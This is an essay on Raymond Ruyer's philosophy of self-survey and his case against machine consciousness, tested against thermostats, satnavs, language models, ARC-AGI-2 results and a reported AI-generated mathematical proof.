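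His second reply was that a brain grows, whereas a bicycle is assembled from separate parts. *Equipotentiality* (2024) describes how, for Ruyer, most organs use up the embryo's openness as they take on a fixed structure, while the brain keeps some of it and applies it to the world. This difference is real, but a common origin does not guarantee present unity, since a heap of sand may come from a single rock. According to Gagnon, Ruyer himself considered origins unimportant in the 1930s, when he held that anyone who rebuilt all the bonds of a living brain would produce a conscious being.

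### The test of a silicon crystal

If bonds are what matter, Ruyer's account of water ought to apply to other substances, including silicon, which most computer chips are made of. Ruyer did not propose this test, but it uses only what he said about the water molecule. In a silicon crystal, each atom shares its four outer electrons with four neighbours. The atoms' wave functions overlap, and physicists describe the electrons by states that extend through the whole lattice. If overlap makes the three atoms in a water molecule one being, it should do the same for the fifty thousand billion billion atoms in a cubic centimetre of silicon.

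Ruyer could accept that a crystal is a true form and call it an enormous molecule. He could still count a mountain as an aggregate, because it contains many separate crystals. He also wouldn't have to say that a computer thinks, because the crystal is the same whichever program it runs, and the same in a blank wafer that runs none. But then the kind of unity he found in water has very little to do with minds. He might instead require a true form to keep forming itself, and say that a crystal merely settles into equilibrium. But if a crystal fails that test, it is hard to see how a water molecule would pass it.

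By the criterion of overlap, a piece of silicon qualifies better as a single being than a brain does. Neurons are separate cells, and at most of their junctions chemicals drift across a gap of about twenty millionths of a millimetre. No shared electron state is known to unite the cortex as one unites the crystal. Ruyer's claims about brains therefore have to rest on how brains grow and on the experience of having one.

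### Deleuze and Guattari move the line

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari adopted the idea of self-survey in *What Is Philosophy?* (1991) but dropped Ruyer's division into individuals and crowds. *What surveys itself?* (2021) finds that they instead divide reality in three, and that they change the idea of self-survey in three ways. First, they drop any suggestion that a surveyor owns what it surveys. Second, they attribute survey to a "multiplicity", a plurality that needs no single individual to unify it. Third, they replace Ruyer's model for everything, a person carrying out a purpose, with one closer to natural selection, in which a thing creates itself in relation to an outside that sets it no goal. Smith notes that they even treated philosophical concepts as absolute forms.

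Sauvagnargues, who writes on Deleuze, gives a reason someone might want such a change. Ruyer compared people taking over the planets with lichen taking over an old wall, as if the lichen were a single determined conqueror. But a lichen is a fungus and an alga living together. It did not grow from a single egg, but it is hardly a crowd like the one in a railway station either. Ruyer admitted that living things often fall somewhere between individuals and organs of a larger individual. Sauvagnargues thinks the lichen should have led him to change his idea of what an individual is.

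## Why Ruyer held that a machine cannot survey itself

Ruyer's case against machine consciousness comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mind is a field that is present to itself as a whole.
2. A machine is a set of parts that act on one another step by step.
3. Parts that act step by step never add up to a field that is present to itself, however many there are and however someone arranges them.
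4. So no machine is a mind.

Functionalists can agree that machines work step by step, but they reject the third premise because they think brains work this way too. Ruyer defended that premise in *Neofinalism* with an image of three men in a row, taken from a poster for Ripolin paint. *Finalism's Family Feud* (2024) quotes the passage. A is a sophisticated automaton in the shape of a man, B is a living man who is deaf, blind and temporarily unconscious in the ordinary sense, and C watches them both. A is a whole only in C's perception, and when its cogs wear out, somebody else has to mend it. B's body keeps itself going whether or not C is looking, and his stomach does not digest itself. But engineers could presumably build an automaton that repaired itself, so Ruyer still had to explain what a machine lacks while it is working properly.

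### The thermostat and the map

Ruyer's explanation relies on a distinction between framing activity, which sets a purpose, and framed activity, which is a mechanism's running within a purpose set for it. Suppose someone comes home to a cold flat and turns the thermostat to 20 degrees. The dial moves an electrical contact towards a two-metal strip that bends as it cools. At 19 degrees the strip touches the contact, current flows and the boiler fires. The air warms, the strip bends back, and at 21 degrees the current stops. The norm of 20 degrees governs the device, but the thermostat contains that norm only as the position of a contact. If a lamp warms the strip, the boiler stays off and the flat stays cold. The thermostat is working exactly as it did before, and only the person in the flat knows that something has gone wrong.

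Blanchard (2016) writes in *Ruyer et le transhumanisme* that a device can maintain a norm automatically, but it runs from one part or one instant to the next and cannot survey itself so as to aim at the norm. McGill's *Tool Module* on cybernetics notes, for example, that raising a thermostat's setting from 21 degrees to 25 takes an intervention from outside the system. A second device could turn the dial, and some thermostats learn their owners' habits, but Ruyer would answer that a learning thermostat also exists because somebody wanted it.

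The human body also regulates its temperature like a thermostat, holding it at about 37 degrees and raising the setting during a fever. Nobody chose that setting, which biologists explain by natural selection. Ruyer thought that living things, including brains, form themselves under norms. As Blanchard stresses, his claim therefore went beyond the truism that people build machines. He thought that every regulator, mechanical or biological, depends on an activity that is not itself a regulator.

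His example of such an activity was choosing a route with all the paths in view together. Gagnon (2013), in *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?*, adds that Ruyer allowed one to draw much the same diagram for a voluntary act as for an automatic machine. A satnav makes the contrast harder to draw than it was in 1958. To find the fastest road from Nancy to Strasbourg, a simple satnav keeps a running total of minutes for each junction it has reached. It repeatedly extends the route with the smallest total by one stretch of road, until that route reaches Strasbourg. Its memory holds many possible routes at once. Ruyer could say that they are there only as books are on a desk, each in its own place, while the processor compares two numbers at a time. A driver with a map sees the main road and the mountain road together and may take the mountain road because it is prettier. In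 Ruyer's view, as Gagnon reports it, a route is good only in relation to what someone values. The satnav counts minutes because its makers and users care about travel time.

So the driver, unlike the satnav, sets an aim. It is less clear that they hold the routes differently, because a neuroscientist examining the driver's brain would also find separate cells exchanging signals.

### Scanning is not reading

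Engineers use the word "reader" for a device that scans a text or picture in order to transmit it. In *La lecture et ses implications*, Ruyer (1966) thought this was the wrong word. A television camera sending back a photograph of the moon goes over the picture point by point and produces a tracing spread out in time. An ordinary photograph takes in the picture all at once but is just as piecemeal, since it records each detail independently of the others. A person's eyes also travel over a page, but if something then had to scan the visual field, the regress of inner viewers would start again. A reader must therefore grasp the signs together. Ruyer's evidence was that a telegraph clerk taking down Morse by ear waits for a group of signals before interpreting them.

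Ruyer considered the reply that a translating machine does more than scan, because it checks neighbouring words and matches a whole group with something in its memory. He compared this to the lock of a safe, which opens only if the entire sequence of letters is right. A lock only lets a certain structure through, even if people say for fun that it recognises its key. It also cannot correct a mistake. A postman reads "Meurte-et-Moselle" without hesitation as the département of Meurthe-et-Moselle, whereas the safe, or the memory of a reading machine, rejects the whole word because of the missing *h*.

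Ruyer found the same ability in an intelligence test that asks which of ROFD, TROENCI, CAMIS, GERSIN and IATF is not a make of car. The answer is presumably Singer, the sewing-machine company, though a British firm called Singer did make cars. He also pointed out that shuffling a pack of cards increases disorder, but a player who sees the cards face up on a table can find any of them and put them back in order. He concluded that consciousness can escape, up to a point, the physical law that disorder increases. He was mistaken, because a sorting machine can also put cards in order, and both the machine and the player use energy to do it, from electricity and food respectively.

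Ruyer thought that a poem composed by a machine gets its sense from whoever reads it, so the reader is its real author. But he did not think all sense comes from the reader. In one intelligence test, people see a grid of drawings with one blank space and have to work out what belongs there. Someone who draws a small circle where the pattern requires a large square is wrong. Ruyer took this as a case of reading a sense that is really in the drawings. He admitted that people had often read too much into things, as when they took the heavens for a lyre or a clock.

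Ruyer's remarks on misspellings are out of date. For each fragment of text, a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, computes how much weight to give the surrounding fragments and adjusts its representation of that fragment accordingly. It therefore uses the rest of the address when it processes "Meurte", instead of rejecting the word because it matches nothing in a list. Ruyer could still say that the weights come from billions of separate multiplications, none of which involves the whole address. But his claim that such a machine could not correct a detail in the light of the whole is false.

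### What became of his predictions

Ruyer had given a more general reason for doubting machines in his 1954 book on cybernetics. The philosopher Matthew Segall (2026), in *Part VI: Ruyer's Origin of Information*, explains that Ruyer built on Wiener's admission that nothing a machine does to a message can increase the information it carries from its source. Ruyer called this the conservation of information. A computer can copy, amplify and correct a signal, but it can no more create information than a pulley can create work. A telephone will not start talking by itself, and static on the line will not gradually turn into a message. If the people at either end were machines of the same sort, Ruyer could not see how any message would ever arise. He thought that a speaker begins with a vague theme and looks for words to express it, and so brings in something that was not already present elsewhere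 in space.

Some of the predictions in that book have failed. Ashley Woodward (2023), in *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla*, notes that Ruyer found it hard to imagine machines succeeding at crosswords, translation or chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the program Dr.Fill outscored every human entrant at the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament in 2021, and machine translation is now routine. Gagnon reports that Ruyer also thought no automaton could replace him in seeing an oak as an oak, but a phone can now name the tree from a photograph of a leaf.

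The grids with a blank space are a more serious problem for Ruyer, because he had used them to show what real reading is. In ARC-AGI-2, a test of this kind, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes the test's organisers, ARC Prize, as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent. Ruyer's argument does not depend on chess or crosswords, but completing a pattern can no longer be used as a sign that someone is really reading.

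Woodward, one of the translators of the 1954 book, defends Ruyer by appeal to framing, since people still begin the process and judge the result. Ruyer had described a car that steers by radar or photoelectric cells, which is close to how many self-driving cars work. He thought it childish to fear that cars would one day go exploring and decide for themselves which roads were scenic. On Woodward's reading, Ruyer would not have been impressed by a car that drives its owner somewhere, but he would have been impressed by one that went out for a pleasant drive while he stayed at home.

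Probably nobody would accept this test. Woodward mentions about twenty self-driving taxis that gathered at an intersection in San Francisco for no obvious reason, and nobody concluded that they had gathered for enjoyment. Serving someone else's purpose also does not show that a thing lacks a mind, since a sheepdog is conscious even though the farmer decides where the sheep should go. Woodward's point is that machines, unlike the dog, have no wants of their own. But the fact that people have so far given machines their tasks is not enough to show this.

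### A proof that nobody had written

Segall defends the conservation of information itself. He calls a language model a "semantic conveyor belt" because he thinks it passes along the meaning that living people put into its training texts. He grants that it can produce new patterns, but says that these are not new meanings. He also cites a 2024 finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models deteriorate when they are trained on data from earlier models. That does not always happen. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, although the rules determined who had won each game and so provided information that its own moves could not.

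A mathematical proof is a better test of Segall's claim. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the problem. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of a certain infinite-dimensional space, maps some smaller part of the space (a closed subspace larger than a single point) into itself. Claude's paper constructs an operator that does not, and a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

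The model cannot have taken this answer from its training texts, because nobody knew it. The proof also doesn't get its sense from the reader, as Ruyer said a machine's poem does. A generous reader can find sense in almost any poem, but a checker will reject a faulty proof however generously it is read.

Segall could reply that a proof never contains more than its axioms, so in that sense the information was there all along. But this is also true of every human proof, so mathematicians would be conveyor belts too. He could say instead that a mathematician starts from a theme and understands the result, whereas in the model's case there is "no one on the line". That may be true, but it is just the claim that the model is not conscious, which the conservation of information was meant to support. Segall is left with the fair but much weaker point that mathematicians posed the problem and are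 the ones who care about the answer.

### Would anyone notice if survey were missing?

Ruyer usually wrote as though survey affects what a being can do. The postman, for example, can correct the address because he grasps it as a whole. If so, a machine without survey should fail at some task. Descartes, as Blanchard recalls, made a similar prediction when he said that a machine could utter words but could not reply sensibly to whatever people said in its presence, which chatbots now do routinely.

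Ruyer made a similar bet about movement. Claparède-Petitpierre (2023), in *Le servo-mécanisme et l'amibe*, quotes him on insects that lose several legs and at once start walking with the others in a new rhythm. The knee-jerk reflex has one fixed form, but an animal in danger will run, swim or crawl, whichever gets it away. Ruyer thought the theme of escape directed these movements. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues described a six-legged robot that found a new way of walking within two minutes of damage to a leg, by trying gaits from a large collection it had built in simulation. The insect still adapts faster, but it is hard to believe that absolute survey is only this difference in speed.

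Perhaps having survey need not affect what a thing can do. A thought experiment in Ruyer's *L'animal, l'homme, la fonction symbolique* (1964) suggests this. He imagines a single-celled animal crawling in a dish whose floor is wired to a man-shaped electronic body. Whenever the cell pushes out a limb, it closes a contact and an artificial leg steps forward. Sensors reproduce the room in miniature on the floor of the dish, so the cell meets an obstacle when the body does. The system then behaves like a man, and Ruyer locates its consciousness in the cell. But an engineer could replace the cell with a chip that closed the same contacts at the same moments, and the body would behave no differently.

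If asked how anyone could know that the chip has no survey, Ruyer would answer that ability does not measure mind. He thought an amoeba was in one respect more conscious than a human being, because all of it is conscious, while a human being has bone and fat cells that are not. Claparède-Petitpierre takes him to separate mind from understanding, so that machines could surpass animals in understanding and still have no mind. A child and a pocket calculator both get 56 from seven times eight, but the shared answer does not show that they reach it in the same way. Engineers can also trace each step in the calculator without supposing that it surveys the calculation as a whole.

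That is a good reason not to credit calculators with minds. But if step-by-step causes are enough to correct a misspelt address, Ruyer can't treat the postman's success as evidence that he has absolute survey. Only the postman's own experience could show that, and outsiders can't inspect it, just as they can't inspect a chip's experience, if it has any.

### Neurons and circuits

Ruyer had already said that signals passing between neurons are how a mind looks from outside. If so, signals passing between transistors might be how another mind looks from outside. Tracing every step in the machine would not rule this out, since a neuroscientist with good enough instruments could do the same for a brain.

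In his 1964 book, Ruyer replied that neurons are living cells, each with its own primary consciousness. He thought cortical neurons were less specialised than bone or blood cells and more like free-living amoebae, improvising patterns of activity as an amoeba improvises limbs. He compared the cortex to *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould whose separate cells gather, crawl off like one giant amoeba and form a mushroom-like structure.

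The slime mould helps Ruyer explain how many cells can be one being. But it also means that a true form can come together from things that used to be separate, so he cannot rule out a computer merely because somebody assembled it. He would have to add that the parts must be alive, and then the material would matter after all. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues reported that they had grown about 800,000 neurons on electrodes and got them to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Requiring living parts would also have the odd consequence of making those neurons a better candidate for a mind than any chess program.

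Chalmers's thought experiment, in which chips replace a person's neurons one at a time, is a harder case for this reply. Ruyer thought prostheses could replace organs that had become mechanical, while consciousness remained in the brain tissue that could still improvise. He might therefore say that consciousness shrinks as the living tissue goes, even if the chips keep the person saying that they see bright red. People can lose part of their minds without noticing, and Ruyer mentions patients with brain damage who talk gibberish and do not realise it. But other people can hear that something is wrong with those patients, whereas Chalmers's subject sounds normal.

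Ruyer could also deny that a chip can do everything a neuron does. He cites then-recent observations that nerve cells move their branches, and if neurons improvise, no list of inputs and outputs would fully describe what they do. The person's behaviour would then break down at some point during the replacement. This reply suits Ruyer better, since survey would again affect what people do. But it would be another prediction about what machines cannot do, and a chip that did everything a neuron does would refute it.
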